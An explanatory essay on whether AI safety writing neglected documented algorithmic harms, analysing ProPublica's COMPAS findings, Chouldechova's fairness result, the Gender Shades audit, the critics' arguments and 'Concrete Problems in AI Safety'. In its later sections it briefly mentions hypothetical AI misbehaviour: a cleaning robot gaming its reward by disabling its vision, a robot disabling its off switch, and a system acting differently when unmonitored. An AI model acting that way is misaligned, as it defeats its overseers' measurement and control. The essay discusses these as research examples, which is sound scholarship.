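# The charge that AI safety writing neglected documented algorithmic harms

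## COMPAS, Gender Shades and the two research communities

AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems. In practice, most of it concerns advanced systems that pursue the wrong goals, are used maliciously or escape human control, and much of it focuses on catastrophic risk, meaning very large-scale harm, up to human extinction. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue what their designers or users intend. AI ethics is research on the harms AI systems cause to people and groups, including discrimination, surveillance and decisions for which nobody is accountable. Within AI ethics, fairness research defines, measures and tries to reduce discrimination by algorithms.

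AI ethics scholars have accused safety writers of neglecting documented algorithmic harms, meaning those shown by evidence from a real system, or of mentioning them only to support arguments about future AI. Among the most common examples are COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, and Gender Shades, an audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Whether safety writers were wrong to leave these cases out depends partly on what the cases established, which is still disputed for COMPAS.

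### What ProPublica found in Broward County

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Tim Brennan, then a professor of statistics, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections program in Michigan, founded Northpointe, the company behind it, in 1989. The scores come from a 137-item questionnaire. Defendants answer some of the items, and officials fill in the rest from criminal records. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that the items do not include race but do include questions about whether a parent ever went to jail and how many friends take illegal drugs. Northpointe kept the exact calculation secret. The company, later renamed equivant, said in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items concern a defendant's needs and are not used to predict risk.

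ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, published its investigation on May 23, 2016. Its reporters chose Broward County, Florida, because the county is large and uses COMPAS when deciding whom to release before trial, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Through a public records request, the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial. They matched each person by name and date of birth to county criminal records running to April 1, 2016, and looked for a new arrest within two years. A check of 400 cases found that 3.75 percent were matched incorrectly. After the reporters removed people whose records covered too short a period, 7,214 remained.

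COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe's own bands call 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and the reporters counted anything above low as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Such a prediction can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a person with a medium or high score who then stays out of trouble, and the false positive rate is the share of such people among everyone who stayed out of trouble. A false negative is a person with a low score who does reoffend, and the false negative rate is the share of such people among everyone who reoffended. These are the counts for the two largest groups:

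| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest within two years | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| ...of whom scored medium or high (false positive rate) | 805 (44.9%) | 349 (23.5%) |
| New arrest within two years | 1,901 | 966 |
| ...of whom scored low (false negative rate) | 532 (28.0%) | 461 (47.7%) |
| Scored medium or high | 2,174 | 854 |
| ...of whom had a new arrest (predictive value) | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

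Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated higher risk, while white reoffenders were much more likely than Black reoffenders to have been rated low risk. The choice of cutoff does not explain this. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as their white counterparts to have scored that high. A regression that adjusted for age, gender, prior crimes and later reoffending still found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score.

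ProPublica took its technique, a table of hits and misses, from a 2006 study of 532 men in a work-release program. In that study, a different risk tool had wrongly marked 42.7 percent of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7 percent of white men.

### Northpointe's reply, and why both findings can hold

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique. In the surviving summary, equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company rejects the conclusion of racial bias and calls the regression misspecified. Its main objection is that the two error rates ignore the groups' different base rates, meaning the share of each group that reoffends. By the statistics Northpointe considered correct, the scores were equally accurate for Black and white defendants.

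The last rows of the table show the comparison the company had in mind. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were arrested again, so such a score indicated about the same likelihood of a new arrest for both groups. In an analysis published in The Washington Post (2016), white and Black defendants with the same score reoffended at roughly the same rate at each of the ten score levels.

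The two sides were asking different questions. A judge, who sees a score but not the future, wants to know how likely someone with that score is to reoffend, and Northpointe's statistic measures this. A defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know how likely someone like him is to get a bad score anyway, which is the false positive rate.

A risk score can be equally reliable in two groups when it flags someone and still have a higher false positive rate in one of them. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, of whom 50 in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. The score flags 50 people in A, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 people in B, of whom 12 reoffend. In both groups, a flagged person has a 60 percent chance of reoffending, and the score misses 40 percent of reoffenders. But it flags 20 of the 50 people in A who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 40 percent, and only 8 of the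 80 in B, a rate of 10 percent. The score doesn't treat group A's members more harshly at any given level of risk, yet those who don't reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged as their counterparts in B.

Raising the cutoff for group A alone would lower its false positive rate, but a flag would then indicate a higher risk in A than in B, and more of A's reoffenders would go unflagged.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved the general result. Write *p* for the base rate, PPV for the predictive value (the share of flagged people who reoffend), and FPR and FNR for the two error rates. Out of a whole group, a share *p*(1 − FNR) consists of reoffenders with a flag. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people who carry a flag and do not reoffend. Dividing by the share who do not reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives

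FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If a score has the same positive predictive value (PPV) for two groups with different reoffending rates (*p*), its false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) cannot both be equal across the groups, unless it never flags anyone wrongly. In the Broward data, *p* was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so a score with equal PPV that wrongly flagged anyone had to differ between the groups in at least one of the two error rates.

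The theorem does not determine the size of the gap or how it divides between false positives and false negatives. On ProPublica's counts, the difference in base rates would make the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one if the other terms in the equation were equal. The actual ratio was about 1.9 because the other two terms also differed. Black reoffenders were more likely than white reoffenders to be flagged, which raised the ratio, and flags were slightly more often correct for Black defendants, which lowered it by a smaller amount.

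ProPublica reviewed the company's claims and stood by its findings. It granted that if Black defendants as a group are rearrested more often, one would expect more of them in the higher bands, but called this "not the whole story". That answer seems right but incomplete. The arithmetic shows that an unequal false positive rate does not prove a score was badly built, but this does not help the people wrongly rated high risk.

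Chouldechova considered a hypothetical rule that gives defendants with high-risk scores a long penalty and everyone else a short one. Among defendants who will not reoffend, the expected difference in penalty between Black and white defendants is then the difference between the long and short penalties multiplied by the difference between the two groups' false positive rates. If a high-risk score added twelve months in custody, then at the Broward rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend on average just over two and a half months longer in custody than their white counterparts.

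No court follows a rule that simple, and ProPublica's statistics compare scores with later arrests, not with judges' decisions. The evidence of how judges used the scores is a handful of cases. Paul Zilly, convicted in Wisconsin of stealing a lawnmower and some tools, had a plea deal for a year in county jail. After seeing his COMPAS scores, the judge rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal, the judge cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence originally without COMPAS. The case shows that a score lengthened a sentence, but not that the racial gap in scores produced a racial gap in sentences.

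ProPublica's data also contain an error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed that the reporters had dropped people assessed after April 1, 2014 who had no new arrest, because two years had not yet passed, but had kept people assessed in the same months who did have one. The file therefore included 998 too many reoffenders, which raised its overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. The error hardly affects the headline finding. The false positive rate depends only on people who did not reoffend, so removing the extra reoffenders does not change it, and the false negative rate barely changes. Predictive values do change, so the error affects Northpointe's favored statistic more than ProPublica's. It also affects Chouldechova's base rates, because she used the same 6,150 Black and white defendants.

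There is a deeper uncertainty that no correction to the file would remove. Both sides treat a new arrest as if it were a new crime. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, the base rates themselves are partly a record of policing, and equal predictive value is a weaker defense than it looks. With that caveat, the difference in false positive rates is about as well established as anything in this field. Whether it deserves the name of bias is a question about which kind of error matters, and statistics cannot settle it. (Researchers soon adopted the Broward file as a standard test set for fairness methods.)

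### The Gender Shades audit

The second case is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested whether commercial gender classifiers worked equally well for everyone. A gender classifier takes a picture of a face and returns "male" or "female". In 2017 several companies sold such classifiers as part of larger packages for analyzing faces. None of the three companies audited published accuracy figures on the established tests for the task.

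Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two existing test sets. People with lighter skin made up 79.6 percent of one and 86.2 percent of the other, and women with darker skin made up only 4.4 percent of the first. A classifier could misclassify most of those women and still have high average accuracy. So Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliamentarians because they are public figures whose photographs are free to use, and these six countries because their parliaments had many women and because African and Nordic skin colors lie near opposite ends of the human range. A dermatologist determined each person's final skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step medical classification. Gender Shades classed the first three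 types as lighter and the last three as darker.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The error rates, in percent, were as follows:

| Classifier | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
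| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Every product did worst on women with darker skin. IBM's classifier misclassified more than a third of them but almost none of the lighter-skinned men, a gap of 34.4 percentage points. Face++ was marginally better on darker men than on lighter men, so skin type alone does not explain the pattern. Darker women made up 21.3 percent of the test set but accounted for between 61 and 72 percent of the errors, depending on the product. An overall error rate, such as Microsoft's 6.3 percent, does not show these differences, and much of the audit's influence on method comes from its case for reporting results by subgroup.

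The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and steadier poses than the African ones, so photo quality might have explained the results. Gender Shades therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose parliament had good, consistent portraits and members of many skin types. The pattern held, and on that subset Microsoft's product made no mistakes about men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8 percent of darker-skinned women.

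Buolamwini and Gebru were careful about the cause. None of the companies described their training data, and darker skin may go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in it. They also left open whether similar gaps would appear in other tasks, such as identifying who a person is, which police forces do when they search databases for a match to a face. "Gender Shades" gives the danger of a false accusation as a reason to care about accuracy across groups, but the audit did not test a police system or follow anyone who had suffered from a mistake. It documented a large, unequal defect in products already on the market. I think it is fair to call that a documented harm only if unequal service counts as harm, or if one adds evidence from elsewhere about how customers used the products.

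### Two communities and a calendar

The academic field of AI ethics has old roots. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022) traces critical writing about computers back to the 1970s and describes a Kansas City police computer of the 1960s that directed officers partly by data on race and neighborhood. The paper uses AI ethics as an umbrella term for work on fairness, accountability, transparency, bias and justice. The field's two leading conferences, FAccT (the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), both date from 2018 and had published 535 papers between them by the end of 2021. Researchers in the field disagree about a good deal, but Birhane and colleagues give a fair idea of its central worry when they warn against speculation "at the expense of currently existing harms to actual people".

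Safety research also has a long prehistory. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, begin their account with Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that if we give a purpose to a machine we cannot easily interrupt, we had better be sure it is the purpose we want. The modern community formed largely around arguments about machines more capable than people, and its central worry is losing control of them. The best known of these arguments is Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The community had no single conference comparable to FAccT, and much of its work appeared as preprints, laboratory reports and posts on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which makes its literature harder to count.

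The two communities' subjects overlap more than their separate venues suggest. Gabriel and Ghazavi discuss COMPAS and Gender Shades in a chapter on alignment, as cases in which technology fails to do what society wants, which they call "social value misalignment". By that definition, a safety writer who ignores COMPAS has ignored part of the subject. COMPAS fits poorly under the narrower definition of alignment as doing what the designer or user intends. By Northpointe's account, the score did what a risk score should do, and the people with a complaint were neither its designers nor its users.

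The ProPublica investigation appeared in late May 2016. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the first widely used agenda for technical safety research, followed in June, while the argument over base rates was still going on. Buolamwini and Gebru presented Gender Shades at the first FAccT conference on February 23 and 24, 2018. Nobody writing in 2016 could have cited Gender Shades, but safety texts from the spring of 2018 onward could have cited both it and the ProPublica investigation.

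## What the critics allege

Critics of AI safety usually make a single complaint, that people who worry about future AI ignore the harm current AI does to people. The complaint contains at least four claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. A safety paper may discuss COMPAS at length and still rank it as a minor problem. Another may rely on invented examples because nobody has yet seen the failure it describes.

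### Four claims and what would test them

The omission claim is that safety writing did not cite or discuss documented algorithmic harms. It is the easiest to check, because anyone can search a text and its references for ProPublica, Buolamwini or "recidivism". But the search proves little unless the searcher chooses the texts beforehand, leaves out those written too early to mention the harms, and compares the result with other fields. Suppose 5 of 100 safety papers mention COMPAS. If 5 of 100 papers on image recognition from the same years also mention it, safety writers ignored it no more than other computer scientists did. If 40 of 100 papers on algorithms in government mention it, the critics' claim is stronger, provided the safety papers dealt with similar questions. A proof about when a machine will let its operators switch it off, for example, would have no need to mention COMPAS.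 The omission claim fails if the texts that defined the field cite and discuss such harms.

The method claim is that safety writers reasoned from imagined failures when real ones were available. To test it, a reader can list a text's examples, mark the invented ones, and look for a real failure of the same type that the author could have known about. The last step matters most because a real case can replace only some invented ones. COMPAS is a good substitute for a story about designers who care about crime but measure arrests and build a system around that measurement, but a poor one for a story about a robot that disables its own off switch. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe are unusual among the critics in making the method claim about a specific text, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

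Critics who make the instrumental-use claim accept that safety writers mentioned the bias cases but object to the purpose. An author might write that today's algorithms already fail, ask the reader to imagine a far more capable one, and never return to the defendants. Counting citations cannot detect this, so a reader has to check whether the passage offers anything that concerns the people harmed, such as an analysis of the cause or a remedy. Scholars in every field use cases as evidence for general arguments, so the accusation holds only if safety writers used these cases for nothing else.

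A text that mentions COMPAS in support of a larger argument is evidence against the claim that safety writing omitted documented harms, but it may support the claim that safety writing used those harms to serve other arguments. A critic who doesn't separate the two claims can treat either a mention of COMPAS or its absence as confirmation. To make the charge testable, the critic has to say in advance what an acceptable treatment of COMPAS would be.

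Finally, critics claim that safety writers ranked documented harms below catastrophic risk without good reason. Some people did rank them lower, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who did so openly in 2023. Whether they had good reason depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how many people it would affect and whether research done now could prevent it. Lists of references can't settle those questions. Many critics add that attention to catastrophe takes attention or money away from present harms. To confirm that, they would have to show that funds, staff or news coverage moved from one subject to the other. If both grew together, that would be evidence against the claim.

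### Distraction from deployed systems

Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, made the charge as early as June 2016, a month after ProPublica published its investigation. In a New York Times opinion article headlined "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", she called the worry about superintelligent machines a distraction from discrimination by existing software, and she used ProPublica's findings as an example. She named Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom as prominent sources of the worry. She argued that affluent white men could treat a future machine as the biggest threat because they seldom suffer from biased software. Her complaint was about priorities, and she aimed it at public warnings more than at research papers. She can hardly have meant that safety researchers had failed to cite ProPublica, since they had had only a month to do so.

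Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo developed the argument in *Nature* that October. *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016) drew on four White House workshops they had helped to organize between May and July. They wrote that hospitals and courts were already using autonomous systems, but that researchers had no agreed methods for assessing the sustained effects on people. They cited a 2013 study in which Google searches for first names common among Black people were 25 percent more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-records searches. They also reported ProPublica's finding about false positives, but did not name COMPAS or mention Northpointe's reply about base rates.

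They divided existing responses to AI's social effects into compliance with rules and good practice, design methods that take users' values into account, and thought experiments. They thought each had value but none was enough, and that thought experiments had come to dominate public debate. The most discussed was the possibility of a highly intelligent system that rules or destroys humanity, for which they cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They made the same complaint about the trolley problem, the puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram from five people toward one, which commentators had applied to self-driving cars. They argued that debating whom the car should hit leaves out how safe a car must be before it goes on the road, and whether the money would do more good in public transport.

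One of the critics' examples is a 2015 study of a machine-learning technique for predicting which pneumonia patients would develop complications. The technique worked well in most situations but advised doctors to send asthma patients home, although asthma puts pneumonia patients at high risk. The hospital had automatically sent asthma patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as people who needed further care. A writer inventing examples could easily have missed this error, because it came from a particular hospital rule. Systems that learn the wrong lesson from their data are also a standard concern of alignment research, so the example shows how much the two fields could have shared.

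Crawford and Calo cited one technical safety paper, by Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, when discussing Google's proposal for a "red button" that would let researchers interrupt a system that seemed to be getting out of control. They presented the button as a company's precaution, alongside Google's repair of an image-recognition program that had labeled a Black couple as gorillas. They did not accuse Armstrong and Orseau, or Bostrom, of leaving anything out. Their article opens with the statement that fears about the future "are distracting researchers" from the risks of deployed systems, but they gave no figures for how researchers used their time or how funders spent their money. The article is persuasive evidence that the harms deserved more study, but its claim of distraction rests on the impressions of two well-placed observers.

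Critics made the same complaint in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most advanced AI systems. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, the critics said the letter paid disproportionate attention to speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing.

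Joy Buolamwini argued the priority claim more fully that year in her book *Unmasking AI*, which also tells the story of Gender Shades. She borrowed the term "structural violence" from the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who used it for harm that institutions cause by keeping people from meeting basic needs. In her argument, an AI system that wrongly denies someone medical care, housing or a job can shorten that person's life, although slowly and with no single event that looks like an attack. People who prioritize catastrophic risk because it threatens lives therefore cannot dismiss present systems as merely unfair. She also argued that calling hypothetical harms more important draws resources and lawmakers' attention away from existing ones.

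Her argument answers the claim that only future AI can be deadly. It has less force against someone who ranks risks by how many people they might kill, because that comparison requires an estimate of the deaths or lost years that present systems cause, and Gender Shades cannot provide one.

### Bender's objection to "schism"

Journalists covering these arguments often described a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the word in a July 2023 post, "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical", after two journalists had asked her about the supposed schism. OODA Loop reproduced the post's opening. Bender argued that a schism happens to something that was once whole, and she denied that safety and ethics had ever formed a single community.

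The two communities' separate origins support her and affect how much blame the omission claim can justify. If the communities were never one, safety writers who did not cite fairness research were behaving as people in neighboring disciplines often do, rather than ignoring former colleagues. A critic can reply that anyone who starts writing about harm from AI ought to read those who have studied it for decades, and that newcomers have a stronger duty to do so. The reply works where the two groups were studying the same problem, but it is weaker where a safety paper dealt with a technical question that no fairness researcher had asked.

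Bender's opening points toward the claims about method and priority. She contrasted people making "a lot of noise" about "fantasies of all-powerful 'AIs'" with people who study and address harms being done now. If the fears are fantasies, adding a few citations of COMPAS would not fix the work, because the problem is its subject. She did not mention COMPAS or Gender Shades in her opening, or single out any safety text.

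The word "schism" has remained in use despite Bender's objection that the two groups were never united. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds "a growing schism" between researchers who want harmless systems. It notes that companies profit more directly from capability than from restraint, a pressure that these researchers might be expected to resist together. Bender's objection to the word doesn't refute the paper's finding, since two groups that were never united can still fail to cooperate.

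### Who decides what safety covers

Other critics wanted to change what counts as safety research. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made that case in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in July 2023. They noted that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. With priorities being set so quickly, they argued, "the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety" was inadequate, and only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that such an approach places the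 risks of a technical system within the larger social systems it belongs to.

A purely technical study of COMPAS would look at the score and its error rates. A sociotechnical one would also examine the police whose arrests enter the records and the judge who raised Paul Zilly's sentence after seeing his score. Lazar and Nelson are therefore making a different method claim from Crawford and Calo's, since a researcher could use only real cases and still study only the software. Lazar and Nelson's remark about the dismissed teams belongs under the priority claim, but it concerns how companies spend money, so it cannot be tested against what safety researchers wrote in their papers.

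Critics disagreed about whether to broaden the term "safety" or resist it. On November 1, 2023, in remarks timed to Britain's AI Safety Summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to include threats to individuals, communities and vulnerable groups as well as to humanity. Many people applauded her for including current harms. But Brian Chen, policy director of Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, objected in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023) that the speech still anchored policymaking to "safe AI". For critics who share his view, adding discrimination to a list of safety problems would not answer the charge.

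Four months later, on March 18, 2024, his organization and 20 other groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, Consumer Reports and Mozilla, wrote to US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The letter concerned the new AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Data & Society described it as a response to some people in industry and government focusing on "existential" risks. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil Society Letter to Secretary Raimondo* (2024) asked NIST to keep "a broad view" of AI safety that covered the full range of algorithmic harms.

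The signatories made the most concrete form of the priority claim. They accepted that novel risks deserved some attention and asked only that this work not come at the expense of work on existing harms. NIST was facing budget cuts, and the signatories acknowledged that it might have to make hard choices. An agency with a fixed budget may have to give up one project to pay for another, but it is harder to show that a whole research field faces the same tradeoff.

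Critics also argued for starting with present harms on grounds that someone worried mainly about catastrophe could accept. Testing systems before release, measuring their effects and correcting the damage help against both familiar and unfamiliar dangers, so an agency that practices on today's systems will be better prepared for future ones. This argument is stronger for institutions, such as a body of trained auditors, than for particular tests. Comparing error rates by skin type, for example, will not reveal whether a system behaves differently when it is not being monitored.

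The signatories' examples included racially biased medical answers and algorithms that cut off care for older patients. On policing, they cited a 2023 New York Times article about a woman who was arrested while eight months pregnant after a false facial-recognition match. They did not name COMPAS or Gender Shades, but the article is more direct evidence of injury than Gender Shades provides.

In a footnote, the signatories also criticized the method of research on existential risks, calling it "often unempirical". They relied on a December 2023 letter to NIST from the science committee of the House of Representatives, which had described findings in the area as "often self-referential". They left out the committee's citations and named no safety paper with the fault. They did cite one paper on safety evaluation, by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, as an example of the sociotechnical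 approach they wanted. Readers therefore cannot tell from the signatories' letter how common the fault was, and the Weidinger paper is a counterexample to the idea that safety research as a whole ignored social context.

By 2025, the AI Now Institute, one of the signatories, had widened its criticism. The institute's *A Roadmap for Action* complains that the best-known accounts of AI risk concern "technically framed bias or existential risks", which are often remote from people's material lives. AI Now would rather discuss the industry's power, including how it controls information and infrastructure and how it weakens workers and citizens. By that standard, even the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe over error rates is too narrow. The critics therefore disagree about what safety writers should have discussed. A safety paper with a careful section on false positives would partly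 answer Crawford and Calo's complaint but do little to answer AI Now's.

### Gebru and Torres on the movement's roots

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, has made the most far-reaching accusation. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Gebru (2022) criticized effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded a good deal of safety research. She described it as overwhelmingly white and male, and wrote that it was driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to spread harmful systems. On this account, the safety movement helped produce the harms as well as overlooking them.

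In 2024 she and the philosopher Émile Torres published a longer explanation in the journal *First Monday*. They asked why so many people treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that people can, as an obvious goal. Their answer was a family of ideas they call TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human lives and abilities. Longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most, or nearly so. The others are related movements, several of which look forward to a future transformed by superintelligent machines.

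*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, argues that much of the motivation for building AGI comes from a framework of values rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. It says that many of the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. People with those attitudes, it argues, build systems that harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, and use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, follows the paper in dividing eugenics into two waves. The later wave is linked to transhumanism partly through the biologist Julian Huxley, a leading British eugenicist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957.

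The accusation about the language of safety is close to the instrumental-use claim, but it concerns talk of safety in general, not the use of particular bias cases. Gebru and Torres's main contribution to the question is an explanation of neglect. They think these ideologies dispose their followers to tolerate harm in the present, according to a TIME profile of Gebru.

Longtermism is the clearest link between the ideas and the neglect. In a 2013 article, Bostrom supposed that Earth could support at least 10^16 future lives. On that figure, reducing the probability of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point saves a hundred million lives on average. Someone who accepts the calculation could also accept everything ProPublica reported about COMPAS and still think work on preventing extinction more important. They could give COMPAS a low priority without disliking the people it misjudged.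 But longtermism would not explain why a writer used invented examples when real ones were available, since even a committed longtermist has reason to want good evidence about how systems fail.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument about testing that does not depend on history. Engineers can use standard methods to check a system built for a specific application. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as "AGI" for safety, according to the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society. Reporters with court records could count COMPAS's mistakes because it had one task, but there is no agreed list of conditions for testing a system meant to do almost anything. The objection is serious, and safety researchers could answer it by showing that they can define and test for particular dangers in general-purpose systems.

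The main objection to the historical explanation is that it commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether an idea is correct by its origin. Huxley's beliefs have no bearing on whether machines might escape human control. Judging ideas by their origin would also discredit ProPublica's result on racial disparities in COMPAS scores, which nobody rejects on those grounds. ProPublica used regression, a method that the eugenicists Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed.

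Gebru and Torres can answer that they are explaining conduct and that the attitudes they describe persist. Ideas do influence what people choose to study, so such an explanation is legitimate in principle, but it needs evidence that safety researchers hold these ideas and that holding them leads to the neglect. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether a label that covers so many beliefs tells us anything. Globaia, in a guide to the paper, adds that people associated with these ideologies do not all hold every view in the bundle, and that many who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies.

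A researcher who has never heard of cosmism may still neglect COMPAS because she inherited her research questions from people or funders committed to one of these ideologies, as Gebru's 2022 essay suggests. If this explains the neglect, safety researchers with ties to effective altruism should discuss documented harms less often than researchers without such ties who work on the same problems. If both groups discuss them equally rarely, the subject matter or ordinary specialization is the better explanation.

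## Invented examples and real failures in the first safety agenda

A single text is the easiest place to judge whether safety writers reasoned from imagined failures when real ones were available. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed five research problems that machine learning researchers could start on at once. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, and the others at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper illustrated all five problems with a fictional robot that cleans an office.

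*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is about accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from the poor design of real AI systems. In a typical accident, a designer has a goal in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it does harm that nobody expected. The definition excludes deliberate misuse, which the paper lists separately as "abuse". It also seems to exclude harm that a designer foresaw and accepted.

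### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. A designer may choose the wrong objective function, the formula that scores how well the system is doing. She may know the right one but have no practical way to check it often. Even with the right objective, the system may learn badly from poor data or through risky trial and error.

| Problem | What goes wrong | The robot's version |
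|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | It knocks over a vase because that is the faster way to clean |
| Reward hacking | The system scores well without doing the job | Rewarded for seeing no mess, it disables its own vision |
| Scalable oversight | People can check only a few of the system's decisions | It has to tell a stray candy wrapper from a stray cellphone without always asking |
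| Safe exploration | The system does damage while trying things out | It puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | The world differs from the training data | It brings a factory's harsh cleaning methods into an office |

The paper also describes real failures. Some of its authors had seen speech recognizers trained on clean recordings do very badly on noisy ones while assigning high confidence to their errors. An evolutionary algorithm meant to produce a timekeeping circuit had instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Advertising systems that displayed popular ads in larger type made those ads even more popular.

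The charge that the paper relied on invented examples is wrong if it means that the paper used no real cases. But its real cases come from engineering, and hardly anyone gets hurt in them. According to the paper, a feedback loop that spoils an advertising system would cause "only a temporary loss of revenue" if engineers caught the fault and replaced the system.

### What the paper does with fairness

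"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions fairness in its introduction, in a list of public concerns about AI. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they "strongly support" work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, then turned to accidents as another class of problem. Near the end, the discussion of related efforts includes one line on how to keep machine-learning systems from discriminating. That line has six references, as many as the line on security and more than those on privacy, abuse, transparency or policy. They include "Fairness Through Awareness", a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, and a 2016 paper by Ifeoma Ajunwa and colleagues on disparate impact in hiring by algorithm. Amodei and colleagues called research on all these topics urgent and expected it to overlap with their own.

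None of the paper's 170 references is to ProPublica. The paper could just about have included one, since two of its web citations have access dates of June 13, three weeks after the investigation came out. It also cites non-academic sources, including blog posts, open letters and a video of someone running arbitrary code inside a Super Mario game. Still, the absence of a three-week-old news report from a long technical paper is very weak evidence of neglect. The absence of any older case of discrimination from the paper's examples is more telling. The study of search advertisements and Black first names, which Crawford and Calo cited that October, was from 2013.

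### Advice and control

One sentence in the paper supports the critics more than the missing reference does. Amodei and colleagues gave three trends as reasons to expect more accidents: the promise of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), more complex agents and surroundings, and greater autonomy. On autonomy, they wrote that systems that only give people recommendations, such as speech systems, typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". They contrasted these with systems in direct control of an industrial process, which can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee.

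COMPAS only gives people a recommendation. When "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out in June 2016, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin was deciding whether a judge could consider that recommendation at sentencing. Eric Loomis had challenged his sentence after the trial judge said that his COMPAS score had influenced it. Three weeks after the paper's release, on July 13, the justices ruled against him 7–0, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2016). They held that judges could use such scores, provided the scores were not the only thing they considered.

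The court found that the judge had independent reasons for Loomis's sentence, so the COMPAS score had not determined it, according to the text of the ruling published by FindLaw. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that a court may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, according to Cetient's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*. It is hard to see how anyone could check whether a judge had considered the score or relied on it. The law professor Christopher Slobogin, quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, said that, other things being equal, a high score would make a minimum sentence or release much less likely, regardless of the warnings.

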